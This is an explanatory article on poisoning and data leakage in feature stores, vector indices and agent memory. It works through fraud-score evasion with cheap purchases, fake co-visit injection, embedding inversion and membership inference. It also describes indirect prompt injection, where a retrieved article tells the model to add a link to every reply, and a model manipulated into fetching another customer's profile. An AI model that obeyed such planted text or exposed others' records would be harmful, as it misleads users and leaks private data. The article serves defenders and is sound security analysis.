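# Poisoning and data leakage in feature stores, vector indices and context stores

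## Feature stores, vector indices and context stores, and who can write to and query them

Many AI systems look up stored data when they answer. Three kinds of storage serve these lookups. A feature store holds computed facts about people and things, such as the number of payments a card has made in the past week, which a bank's fraud model fetches. A vector index holds documents in a form that a program can search by meaning, so a support chatbot can fetch the help article closest to a question. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call software tools, and its prompt is the text it receives before it answers. A context store holds the facts, summaries and past interactions that an agent reads into its prompt, such as notes on its last conversation.

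Anyone who can write to a store can change the model's answers, which is called poisoning, and anyone who can query the store, directly or through the model, may extract private data. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 studies of these security problems and observes that an attacker "need not touch the model or the user-visible prompt".

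*Building AI Agents with Feast* (Kathole, April 2026) describes a small demonstration customer-support agent that uses all three stores. Feast is an open-source feature store. The demonstration has three invented customers and six support articles. One customer, Alice Johnson (customer number C1001), wants to know how to set up single sign-on (SSO), which lets her team use one company login for many applications.

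### Features and entity keys

A feature is a computed value about one entity that a model takes as input. IBM's *What is a feature store?* gives the number of transactions in the past week and the location of recent purchases as examples from fraud detection. A feature store usually has two halves. The offline store keeps past values for training models, and the online store is a fast database of current values for models in use. Both halves share one definition of each feature, because computing a value even slightly differently for training and for live use can degrade the model's predictions.

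Alice's profile has seven features: name, email address, plan tier, account age in days, total spend, open tickets and satisfaction score. The agent looks them up by entity key, the identifier under which the store files the values, which for Alice is C1001. A key can have several parts. Feast's *Data model and concepts* gives the example of (1001, 5), which identifies a customer and a country. A feature can also belong to no entity. Feast's *Entity* gives the example of the daily number of transactions across a whole service. A false value in such a global feature affects every prediction that uses it, not just answers about one customer such as Alice.

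Lookup by key is exact, so the store returns either the row for C1001 or nothing. It is also fast enough to run in bulk. *Inside the feature store powering real-time AI in Dropbox Dash* (Shang and Nabirkin, 2025) describes a Feast-based system that ranks work documents for people and agents. A single search triggers thousands of feature lookups that must finish in less than a tenth of a second, so no person could inspect the values before they reach the model.

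### Searching by meaning

The support articles need a different kind of lookup because Alice does not know the number of the article she wants. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches stored passages and gives them to a language model with the question. Arceo's *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Feast* divides RAG into seven steps. Four happen in advance: collect the text, cut it into chunks, convert each chunk into an embedding, and store the result with an identifier. The other three happen when a question comes in: retrieve the matching chunks into the model's context, call the model, and return its output.

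A chunk is a passage-sized piece of a document. OpenAI's hosted search service uses chunks of 800 tokens by default, with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours, according to its guide, *Retrieval*. A token is a word or a fragment of one. In a long file, every token except those near the start and end therefore falls into two chunks.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, placed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The Feast demonstration uses lists of 384 numbers. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two such lists when one treats them as arrows from the same origin:

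cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. A result of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

Two numbers are enough to do it by hand. Suppose the first measures how far a text concerns logging in and the second how far it concerns billing. (Real embeddings have no such readable axes.) A question purely about logging in is the query (1, 0). The index holds three documents: A at (0.8, 0.6), B at (0.6, 0.8) and C at (0, 1). Every arrow has length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the bottom of the fraction drops out:

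- A: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8
- B: 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6
- C: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

Top-k retrieval returns the k items with the highest scores. With k = 2, the model receives A and B. With k = 3, it also receives C, even though C is unrelated to the question, because there are only three items. Arceo's sample query requests three results. OpenAI's service returns up to ten by default and up to fifty on request, and a developer can also set a minimum score.

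Embeddings find matches that a keyword search would miss. OpenAI compares three sentences with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question, yet its cosine similarity is 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake has the highest keyword overlap of the three, at 40%, but the lowest cosine similarity, at 28%. The score measures only closeness of meaning, so a false article about single sign-on can score as well as a true one, regardless of who wrote either one.

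Comparing the query with every chunk is practical for six support articles but becomes slow with millions of chunks. Approximate nearest-neighbour search is faster because it examines only a promising part of the index, though it sometimes misses a close match. The index type in Arceo's configuration, for instance, groups vectors into clusters and searches the clusters nearest to the query. Feast's connector for the MongoDB database considers ten candidates for each result requested, with a minimum of 100, so it considers 100 candidates for a request of five results and 200 for a request of twenty.

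### Notes on past conversations

The agent's third source is its memory, which has five fields for each customer: the last topic, how the agent resolved it, the number of interactions, the customer's preferences and any open issue. Agent memory is the part of a context store that the agent's own sessions write.

"Context store" is a loose industry term. Winks, in *Context Graph vs Context Store*, applies it to any layer that serves context to agents, from a simple cache to a company-wide data catalogue, and notes that different teams use the same words for quite different architectures. Winks works for Atlan, which sells such a catalogue, so the page is better evidence of how people use the term than of which product to buy. Airbyte's *Top 10 Context Stores for AI Agents* uses the term just as broadly, listing Atlan's catalogue alongside a vector search product. Developers also use "memory"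 loosely. According to *Agent memory*, from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, they use the word for saved conversations, instruction files, searchable document collections, half-finished workflows and stores that several agents share.

### One question, from lookup to prompt

Feast's tutorial for the demonstration shows what happens when Alice asks how to set up single sign-on (SSO) for her team. The calls use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and use outside tools.

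1. The agent looks up its memory under C1001 and finds no earlier interactions.
2. It looks up the profile under the same key. Alice is on the enterprise plan, has spent $24,500 and has one open ticket.
3. It searches the knowledge base. The best match is an article entitled "Configuring single sign-on (SSO)".
4. The program adds all three results to the prompt and calls the model again. The model tells Alice that her plan includes SSO and which settings page to open.
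5. The program saves a note that the topic was SSO setup.

When Alice follows up later, step 1 returns that note, and the agent greets her by mentioning the earlier topic. If she had asked only which plan she was on, the model would have needed only the profile. In the live version, the language model chooses which lookups to run, but the surrounding program always saves the note.

The model also fills in the customer number for each lookup. If someone manipulated the model into entering C1002, it would request another customer's profile. Kathole describes permissions for tables and for the accounts that software runs under, but does not mention permissions for individual customers. Kathole's sample reply to Alice mentions a dedicated Slack channel and credits the stored features for the personalization, but none of the seven profile fields contains a Slack channel. The channel may come from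 an article, but Alice cannot tell from the reply because all three results reached the model as text in one prompt.

### Three stores in one product

The profile, the articles and the memory are all tables in the same Feast installation. *Using Feast's OpenAI Compatible Search API*, by Patel and Kathole, lists feature lookup, vector search and writing back an agent's state among the functions of one server. Trollope (2026), in *Context is all you need*, announced Redis Iris, which likewise combines business records, vector search and agent memory. VentureBeat's *Context architecture is replacing RAG* describes similar moves by Oracle, a database company, and Pinecone, which makes a vector database.

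There is a security argument for merging these stores. Kathole complains that teams put agent memory into whatever database is at hand, with no permissions or audit trail, whereas in Feast the memory comes under the same rules as every other table. In *Native MongoDB Support in Feast*, Bisht makes a similar case for keeping operational data, features and vectors in one database, which replaces three sets of credentials with one. But separate credentials limit what a thief can reach with any one of them. In Bisht's sample configuration, the online and offline stores share a connection string, so anyone who obtains it can reach both.

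### How content enters

The routes into the stores differ mostly in how far they extend beyond the people who run the system.

| Route | What arrives | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Batch job | The latest values from a data warehouse | Anyone who can change the source tables |
| Event stream | Clicks, purchases and similar events, often within seconds | The users whose actions the events record |
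| Direct write | Values that another program has computed | Any program with write permission |
| Crawler | Web pages reachable from a starting address | Whoever publishes on those pages |
| Shared folder or wiki | Colleagues' documents | Everyone who can edit them |
| User input | Uploaded files and messages | The user |
| The agent itself | Notes on what it has read and done | Whoever wrote the text that the agent read |

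Features traditionally enter a store through batch jobs. Feast's *Data ingestion* describes how a scheduled command copies the latest value for each entity from the warehouse into the online store. Feast does not manage the underlying data, so the command also copies any errors in the source table. Streams update features faster and respond more directly to what users do. At Dropbox, opening a document should influence a person's next search within a few seconds. Outsiders can therefore change some feature values through their behavior alone. Some values also come directly from the request being answered, without being stored first.

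Feast's *Write Patterns* distinguishes between sending raw data, from which Feast computes the feature, and sending a finished value. This matters for checking because a finished value arrives without the calculation behind it. Dropbox writes finished relevance scores from a separate language-model pipeline directly to its feature store, so one model's output becomes another model's input within seconds.

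Documents come from a wider range of contributors. AWS's *Web Crawler* starts from addresses the customer specifies, follows links within set limits, and adds the pages to a knowledge base. Since September 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base introduces user-managed setup* (2026), people have been able to link SharePoint, OneDrive and Confluence by signing in with their own accounts. Previously, they needed credentials that often only an administrator could issue. The older method remains available for production systems. The new one saves a team building a prototype days of waiting, but it also removes a point at which an administrator might have asked who can edit the folder.

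The last and newest route in the table is through the Feast agent's memory. The agent saves its note after every turn, whatever the conversation contained, which gives outsiders a way to write to memory. Kathole makes saving automatic because a model that had to decide when to save might fail to do so. According to the tutorial, typed fields also prevent corrupt writes. They stop a program from putting text where a number belongs, but they don't keep false statements out of text fields. The model in the demonstration has only reading tools, but Kathole notes that common agent frameworks automatically discover Feast's general tools, including the one for writing to the online store. A team that connects its agent this way without restricting permissions also lets the model write to the store.

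### How content leaves

Data leaks most visibly through the model's answers. The model can repeat anything the program puts into the prompt, including Alice's spending and the notes about her.

OpenAI's search function returns the text of each matching chunk with its score and source file, so a person with direct access to the search can read stored passages without going through a model. A search can also return raw vectors, and Arceo's and Bisht's sample queries both request the stored embedding along with the text. Researchers have shown since 2020 that text can often be recovered from an embedding, such as a list of 384 numbers.

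Copies are harder to track. Backups contain everything in the database, which in a merged store includes customer records, vectors and memory. Kathole sees an advantage in letting analysts query agent memory offline and in sending records of each retrieval to monitoring tools. Arceo recommends logging the retrieved passages so that engineers can later use them to improve the model. These practices are sensible, but each creates another place from which the data can leak, and deleted data has to be removed from every copy. AAIF points out that removing a conversation does little if its contents survive in a summary, a cache or another agent's memory. Removal can lag even in the original store. OpenAI warns that a deleted file may keep appearing in search results for a short time.

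### Kinds of attack

Security engineers traditionally sort attacks by the security property they violate, and Xu and colleagues apply this scheme to retrieval. An integrity attack makes the system retrieve, produce or act on content the attacker chose, as when Alice receives the wrong SSO settings. An availability attack makes the system refuse or fail to answer legitimate questions. For example, a planted passage might lead the agent to decline every question about SSO. In a confidentiality attack, the attacker infers or extracts protected content, such as another customer's notes.

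Of the 64 attack papers in the survey, 42 cover attacks that begin by planting content before retrieval, and 16 cover attacks that extract private knowledge. Only four of the 56 defence papers focus on the point where content enters the store, so defences there appear to be less studied. These counts reflect what researchers study and are weak evidence of how often either attack occurs in practice.

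Planted content can be a falsehood or an instruction. A falsehood is a wrong statement that the model takes as fact. If a forged article gives the wrong address for a company's login service, the model can work as intended and still pass the error on to an employee. An instruction is text addressed to the model, such as a line in an article telling it to add a certain link to every reply. Researchers call planting such text indirect prompt injection, because the command arrives in retrieved material instead of coming from the user. It can work because a prompt carries commands and reference material in the same stream of text.

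Planted commands and false statements call for different defences. A filter may detect a command in the middle of a help article, because no command belongs there. A forged article that gives the wrong address reads like any other, so catching it requires knowing the right address or who wrote the page. Xu and colleagues find that general protections against prompt injection help once retrieved text reaches the model, but do not by themselves prevent poisoning of the document collection or extraction of private data. AAIF makes a related distinction for memory: a web page is a source, a note about the page may become a memory, and neither should gain the authority of an approved instruction merely because the agent kept it.

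Store poisoning also differs from training-data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. Training on those examples changes the model's parameters, so the effect remains after the examples are removed, until someone retrains or otherwise repairs the model. Store poisoning does not change the parameters and takes effect when the system answers. It can begin as soon as the store accepts the poisoned item, and it ends once that item and every copy derived from it are removed.

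One bad record can corrupt both what a store serves and what a model learns. If engineers follow Arceo's advice and train on logged retrievals, a planted passage can pass from the store into the model. The path is even shorter in feature stores, because the history they keep for training comes from the same sources as the values they serve to live models.

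## Feature values that outsiders can move, from 2017

Companies created feature stores because they kept rebuilding the same features. In 2017 Uber introduced Michelangelo, its internal machine-learning platform. Before then, by Uber's account, its data scientists built models with whatever tools they preferred, and separate engineering teams wrote one-off systems to run them. As a result, feature values could differ slightly between training and live use. Michelangelo's feature store prevented such differences by letting a team define a feature once, under one name, and use it for both training and live predictions.

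Teams could also use each other's features. The store already held about 10,000, and a team could share one by adding little more than an owner and a description. Uber's *Palette Meta Store Journey* describes the collection as partly crowd-sourced within the company. Feast and commercial products from AWS, Databricks and Snowflake offer the same kind of service. But one wrong value can cause wrong predictions in every model that uses the feature. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) warns that reuse can create undocumented links between projects. The people who repair a bad feature may then not know which models have used it.

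### From an event to a stored value

Uber's meal-delivery service predicts delivery times from features such as a restaurant's average preparation time over the past seven days and over the past hour. The two averages reach the live model by different routes, and different people can alter each one along the way.

A scheduled job computes the seven-day average and copies it into a fast database every few hours or once a day. Feast's term for copying values from the offline store to the online store is materialization. Anyone who can edit the source tables or the job can change the result. The restaurant can also change it gradually by working slowly. If orders arrive evenly over 70 opening hours a week, one hour of slow work shifts the weekly average by a seventieth of the added delay per order, but shifts the hourly average by the full delay.

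The hourly average is computed from a stream of events that each order produces. A program continuously recomputes the average and writes it directly to the live database, with a copy to the training history. Snowflake's *Serving online features* gives a typical delay of under 200 milliseconds from event to served feature, so anyone whose actions produce events can change the average almost immediately.

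In a push write, another program sends the feature store a finished value. Aerospike's *Push sources and velocity features* describes a fraud-detection program that counts each card's transactions over five minutes and pushes the counts to Feast. Any person or program with write permission can push a false count. According to Feast's *Push*, several groups of features can draw on one push source and a single push updates them all, so a false count can affect several groups at once.

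Pushes can also change historical data. According to AWS's *PutRecord*, a record goes to both the online and offline stores if its event time is newer than the stored record's, but only to the offline store if it is older. A backdated false record would therefore alter the training history but not the values served live, so monitoring live predictions would not reveal it.

The registry is the catalogue of feature definitions. Feast's *Registry* recommends keeping them in a version-controlled repository, deploying changes automatically and restricting write access in production. By default, though, the registry is a single file. Someone who can overwrite that file, or get a change approved in the repository, can redirect a feature to another source for every restaurant.

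Time-to-live is how long a stored value remains usable. In Kathole's customer-support demonstration, it is one day for customer profiles, seven days for help articles and 30 days for agent memory. The engineers who define the features set these periods, but anyone who can trigger a new write can renew a value. Aerospike applies the expiry period to a whole record at every write. Several groups of features about one card can share a record, so updating one group can keep an old value in another from expiring.

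Expiry also does little to protect training data. Since 2023 AWS has let customers have expired records deleted from the online store, but the offline store only receives a marker noting the deletion and, according to AWS's *Delete records from your feature groups*, keeps all records. Feast counts time-to-live backwards from the date of each training example, according to its *Point-in-time joins*. A false value from March that expired the same day can still enter a training example dated March when engineers retrain the model in December.

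### Three ways to poison a feature

An attacker can change a feature's value by producing real events that affect it, writing a false value to the store, or changing the transformation, the code that computes the feature. If the feature is a restaurant's average preparation time, a rival could raise it by placing awkward orders that slow down the kitchen. Someone with write permission could set it to five minutes. Someone who can edit the code could replace the average with the minimum, which would make every restaurant look fast.

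Recomputing a feature from the original events exposes a direct write, because the stored value no longer matches. It does not expose a changed transformation, because the check runs the same altered code, but the code's version history or lineage records of how each value was produced might. None of these checks detects manipulation through real events, because the orders happened, the code is correct, and the stored average is accurate.

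Published research rarely tests feature stores, and attacks on a live one are hard to find even in the literature of 2025 and 2026. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) comes close. It uses Michelangelo as one of two reference systems and lists the feature store among 15 components that need protection. But the poisoning techniques it describes corrupt a model through its training data, and the feature store appears mainly as a place from which private training data can leak. None of its 21 techniques changes a live feature value in the store. It is therefore unknown how often direct writes and altered transformations happen in practice, and the documented cases involve real events.

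### Fake visits and a cart of phones

The most thorough of these cases concerns "people who viewed this also viewed" recommendations, which depend on co-visits. A co-visit occurs when the same person visits two items, such as two videos in one browser session. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked five large websites by having a computer visit chosen pairs of items. They did not establish whether the sites used feature stores, but a co-visit count is the kind of value a feature store holds, since it is computed from events and stored under a pair of items.

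The usual score for two items i and j is

similarity = w_ij / f(w_i, w_j)

where w_ij is the number of co-visits and w_i and w_j are the total visits to each item. According to an earlier paper by YouTube's engineers, YouTube used the product w_i × w_j for the bottom of the fraction. Take a video with 1,000 visits. A popular video with 10,000 visits, 500 of them shared, scores 500 / (1,000 × 10,000) = 0.00005. An obscure one with 500 visits, 100 of them shared, scores 100 / (1,000 × 500) = 0.0002, four times as much with a fifth of the shared visits. YouTube excluded items below a minimum number of visits, but above that minimum the formula favours little-known items, which are the ones an advertiser would want to promote.

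The team used one ordinary server and a $10-a-month service that hid its location behind more than 100 addresses. On each site it chose 40 items at random, 20 to promote and 20 to push out of other items' recommendation lists. It spent about a week estimating how each site's recommender worked and three weeks attacking. On YouTube it made roughly 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours. Changes appeared in the lists after 24 to 48 hours.

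On YouTube, each promoted video appeared in the lists of more than 200 other videos on average, and those videos had over 600,000 views between them. That total includes earlier views, and the team did not measure how many people later saw or clicked on the promoted videos. The team changed more than half of the lists it targeted. The success rate was lower on eBay, where the team had to guess items' popularity because eBay did not show view counts, and had to create ten accounts because eBay gave more weight to registered users. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 others, and on LinkedIn, a promoted profile gained about 15 appearances.

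Yang and colleagues left open whether the attack would work on the deep-learning recommender that YouTube had begun to use. Gong later studied that type of system with Huang, Mu and others in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2021).

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert changed a feature value with physical objects. In February 2020 Weckert published a video of a red handcart carrying 99 smartphones through the streets, all running Google Maps. The map showed a traffic jam wherever the cart went. According to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), each phone had its own Google account and SIM card, and Weckert had borrowed or hired them for a single day after more than a year of planning. Others later produced a jam with as few as 20 phones. When a street turns from green to red, the app sends drivers another way, according to *Google Maps Hacks*,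 the Japan Media Arts Festival's page for an award the work received.

Weckert's cart was a performance, without a control street or a count of diverted cars, so it shows that an outsider could move the value but not how reliably. Weckert got the idea at a May Day demonstration three years earlier, when he noticed that the map showed a huge jam in a place with no cars, because the crowd was walking slowly with phones in their pockets. Android Authority (2020) reported that Google replied good-humouredly to the stunt and said it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions, but not yet from wagons. Every phone in the cart reported its true position, and the error came from treating a slow phone as a slow car.

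### A fraud score that cheap purchases lower

A small invented model shows how the same thing can happen at a bank. It uses two features of a payment card: the number of payment attempts in the last hour, and the number of recent successful purchases, say over the past month. Many attempts in an hour may mean that a thief is trying out a stolen card, and a record of successful purchases suggests a normal customer. The model computes

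log-odds = −3 + 0.4 × (attempts in the last hour) − 0.5 × (recent successful purchases)

and converts the log-odds z to a fraud score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The bank blocks any payment that scores 0.5 or more.

| Attempts in the last hour | Recent purchases | Log-odds | Fraud score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Blocked |
| 8 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.43 | Allowed |
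| 8 | 4 | −1.8 | 0.14 | Allowed |
| 12 | 4 | −0.2 | 0.45 | Allowed |
| 13 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Blocked |

Eight attempts on a card with no purchases lead to a block. If the thief makes four cheap purchases over the preceding days, the same eight attempts score 0.14, which is below the blocking threshold. One purchase would have been enough to avoid the block, and four raise the number of attempts allowed from seven to 12. The purchases cost the thief nothing because they are charged to someone else's card. They are also real, and the feature store counts them correctly.

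Real fraudsters have a harder task. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) distinguish raw features, such as the amount of a payment, from aggregated features, which summarize the past transactions of a card or a payment terminal. A fraudster chooses the amount but usually can't see the history. To set an aggregated feature to an exact value, the fraudster must know both the feature code and that history, and earlier studies assumed that the attacker had first put malware on the victim's device. Lunghi and colleagues also cite evidence that most fraudsters ignore the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a stolen card. But the thief in the example only needs to guess the direction, because any extra purchase lowers the score, whatever the card's history. The card does need to stay active for several days.

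Research on attacks against fraud models mostly does not involve tampering with the feature store. The FRAUD-RLA attack learns by trial and error which amounts and other controllable values get a payment accepted, and it leaves the stored history alone. It was effective on three datasets against two fraud detectors. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) edits the model's inputs directly. In one fraudulent transaction, it left the time almost unchanged and shifted 28 abstract features, each a mathematical blend of the original data, by about 2.2, and the model then accepted the payment. This is good evidence that the model is fragile but weaker evidence about actual fraud, because a thief would have to find real purchases that produce those 28 shifts.

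### How the bad value enters the training history

The store keeps the values the model used for its decision, here eight attempts and four purchases. They become a training example once the bank labels the payment "fraud" or "genuine", which may take weeks. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out that human investigators often examine suspicious transactions before the bank blocks a card. A payment that scores 0.14 is unlikely to reach them, so its label will probably depend on whether the cardholder notices and complains.

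If the cardholder complains, the example enters the history as fraud, and retraining makes the model give less weight to purchases. Without a complaint, it enters as genuine, along with the four small purchases. Suppose enough such examples reduce the weight on attempts from 0.4 to 0.3. Eight attempts with no purchases then give log-odds of −0.6 and a score of 0.35, so the next thief doesn't need to make the small purchases first.

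Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested this kind of poisoning on several fraud detectors with data from two real banks. The attack worked even when the attacker knew very little about the detector. Their countermeasure, which trains the model in advance to recognize evasive transactions, reduced the amount stolen by up to 100%.

Engineers have to choose between a feature history that matches what the live model received and one they can correct. Suppose the bank discovers the fraud and changes the card's purchase count back to zero. By default, Feast's training joins select values by the time they refer to, and if two values refer to the same time, the joins use the one written later. The correction therefore replaces the bad value, but the joins also accept a false value that someone writes months later with an old date. An optional filter admits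 only values that already existed at the time of each training example. It excludes the backdated value as long as the creation dates are accurate, but it also excludes the bank's correction.

Defenders can also screen events before any model learns from them. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that filters out untrusted traffic, then learns rules for a web firewall from the rest. A bank could similarly leave out purchases on recently stolen or newly issued cards, but its model would then learn less about new customers.

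### What lookups can expose

A feature store returns data to anyone who has permission and knows a key. Keys such as C1001 are easy to guess, and Kathole's sample request takes a list of customer numbers, so a single call can cover many customers. Even an empty reply shows that no such customer exists. Working out whether a particular record is in a store is called membership inference.

Feature values can reveal more than their names suggest. Feast gives the categories of a customer's latest purchases as one example of a streaming feature, and these could point to a pregnancy or an illness. Stores also hold predictions, such as churn probability, the estimated chance that a customer will leave, which Kathole lists among the values an agent can fetch. The customer may never have told anyone about plans to leave.

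Inside a company, features are often less protected than the data behind them. Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform*, report that some companies let developers across the organization use features computed from data those developers aren't allowed to open. Shared keys make this worse because they let people combine features. If one team publishes spending by customer number and another publishes locations by the same number, a third can join the two and learn where the high spenders live, although nobody approved that combination. Permissions for individual features reduce the problem, but someone still has to consider the combinations.

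Public results can also leak private information. Yang and colleagues describe an attack by Calandrino and colleagues, who took products a person had publicly reviewed and tracked changes in those products' recommendation lists. When a new item appeared in many of the lists at once, they inferred that the person had bought it. The attack worked on Amazon and three other sites.

Sage, the system that Lécuyer and colleagues built, limits such leaks with differential privacy, which adds random noise to a computation so that the result barely depends on any one record. Formally, if D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, then for every set S of possible results

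P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Each release of a model or statistic uses part of a fixed privacy budget, and the ε values of successive releases add up. Sage divides incoming data into blocks, such as one per day, and stops using a block when that block's budget runs out.

Adding noise suits features computed from many people's data, such as the average speed of New York taxis at each hour, one of Sage's examples. It cannot protect a lookup of one customer's spending, because enough noise to hide that customer's records would make the value useless to the fraud model. Sage's main guarantee covers single events, such as one taxi ride, and is weaker for someone with hundreds of them.

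### Range checks, rate limits, delays and drift monitoring

A range check rejects impossible values, such as a preparation time of minus three minutes or a card with 10,000 purchases in an hour. It catches many programming errors and careless forgeries. But it would accept four small purchases, or the speed of each phone in Weckert's cart, because those values are within any sensible range.

Rate limits restrict how many events one account or address can contribute. Yang and colleagues suggest requiring a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, after perhaps ten visits in five minutes, and limiting how often a registered user can count towards one pair of items. Both measures make the attack harder, but people and machine-learning programs can solve the puzzles, and an attacker with many accounts, such as Weckert, who had 99, stays below every limit. The team also considered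 hiding information from attackers. In a simulation, showing view counts only in steps of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, and attackers who saw only the recommendation lists still had almost a third of the effect that fully informed attackers had.

The bank can delay some features. If it counts a purchase only after a month without a complaint, the thief's four purchases add nothing and the eight attempts still score 0.55. However, honest customers with new cards must then wait a month for their purchases to count, and a patient thief can wait too if the cardholder notices nothing. Delaying the count of attempts wouldn't work, because the thief would finish before the bank used it.

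Drift monitoring compares a feature's current distribution with an earlier one and raises an alarm when they diverge. Uber connected its batch jobs to similar monitoring to detect errors in its code and data quickly. A changed transformation would probably set off an alarm because it affects every entity, but a targeted attack might not. If thieves add four purchases to each of 200 cards at a bank with a million cards, the average number of purchases per card rises by 0.0008, far less than it would change on an ordinary weekend. Lowering the alarm threshold brings false alarms, because honest spending changes too. If the bank keeps updating its baseline, the monitor will come to treat a slow enough attack as normal.

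## Text recovered from stored vectors, from 2020

An embedding is a row of several hundred numbers that, unlike a purchase count, mean nothing to a person reading them. Many engineers therefore assumed that text could not be recovered from its embedding, and that they could share embeddings more freely than the text. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes systems that computed embeddings on a user's device and sent only the vectors to a service provider, to protect the user's words. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026), companies still commonly assume that storing vectors protects privacy.

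The belief had a reasonable basis. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of 32 tokens, too many to embed them all and find the right one. But a vector is large enough to encode a short text. Picking one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so 32 tokens take about 480 bits, while a vector of 768 32-bit numbers holds 24,576 bits. Whether the vector preserves the words depends on the embedding model.

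### Words and authors

Embedding inversion means reconstructing a text from its embedding. Song and Raghunathan tried it on 100,000 sentences from books. Their attacker had the embeddings and could submit other texts to the same model. The attacker embedded 200,000 different sentences from the same collection and trained a small neural network to predict, from an embedding alone, which words the sentence contained.

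On four embedding models, the predictions scored between 55 and 74 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes missed words and wrongly added ones. Training on Wikipedia instead of books lowered the scores by less than five points, so the attacker did not need texts that resembled the victim's. The method recovered words but not their order, which leaves it unclear who did what to whom but would still expose a diagnosis or a surname.

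Song and Raghunathan also tested attribute inference, which extracts a fact that the text may never state, using authorship as their example. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each author, a simple classifier working on embeddings identified authors among hundreds 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods. They attribute this to how such embedding models learn. Training moves the vectors of neighbouring sentences closer together, and neighbouring sentences usually have the same author, so the vectors pick up traces of style along with meaning.

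### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole texts in the right order. Their method, vec2text, looks for the text x whose embedding φ(x) lies closest to the target vector e:

x̂ = the text x that maximizes cos(φ(x), e)

1. A language model trained on millions of texts and their vectors drafts a guess from the target vector.
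2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model that produced the target.
3. The program compares the two vectors and computes the difference between them.
4. A second language model receives the guess, both vectors and the difference, and writes a corrected text.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4, up to 50 times in the main tests. In the strongest version it follows several candidate texts at once and keeps the closest.

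In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name and country but the wrong birth year and town, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right year and profession. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched exactly, with a similarity of 1.00.

Most of the method's accuracy comes from the comparison in step 3. In a separate test, the method recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, but only 4.2% when the correcting model did not receive the embedding of its latest guess.

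Recovery depends heavily on length:

| Text | Average length in tokens | Embedding model | Recovered exactly | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 16 | OpenAI ada-002 | 66% | 99 |
| Wikipedia passages | 32 | GTR-base | 92% | 99 |
| Web passages | 32 | OpenAI ada-002 | 61% | 96 |
| Web passages | 81 | OpenAI ada-002 | 8% | 84 |

For news articles cut at 128 tokens, the word overlap fell to about 52. Morris and colleagues didn't test longer text, and OpenAI's default chunks are 800 tokens. A vector of a full-sized chunk probably reveals the chunk's topic and some of its words, but these experiments don't show that an attacker could read the chunk. Agent memory is more exposed because a note such as "asked about SSO setup" is only a few tokens long.

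An inexact reconstruction can also do harm. Morris and colleagues used vectors to reconstruct the first 32 tokens of hospital notes, to which earlier researchers had added fake patient names. They recovered only 26% of these excerpts exactly, but 89% of the full names.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiment and recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages. They also found that the attack is sensitive to text length. An inversion model trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 5% of the 32-token web passages, against 61% for the original team's specialized model. The same 128-token model recovered 36% of easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones, although it had never trained on passwords. An inversion model for GTR recovered no passwords.

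Newer commercial embeddings remain vulnerable. In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly from the OpenAI vectors and 31.6% from the Mistral ones. They used only five rounds of correction and followed one candidate at a time, so an attacker who used more rounds or followed more candidates might recover more. But many health prompts begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess. The OpenAI figure was 24.5% for general instructions.

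### What the attacker needs

Attackers can obtain vectors from a stolen backup, an exposed server or an insider at a hosting company. To use vec2text, they must also be able to query the embedding model that made the vectors, which is easy when the model is public or anyone can buy access to it. At 2023 prices, embedding five million training texts cost about $35, and the slowest model took two days to train on four graphics processors. Elaasar and Lopes needed about two and a half days on five processors for each commercial embedding model.

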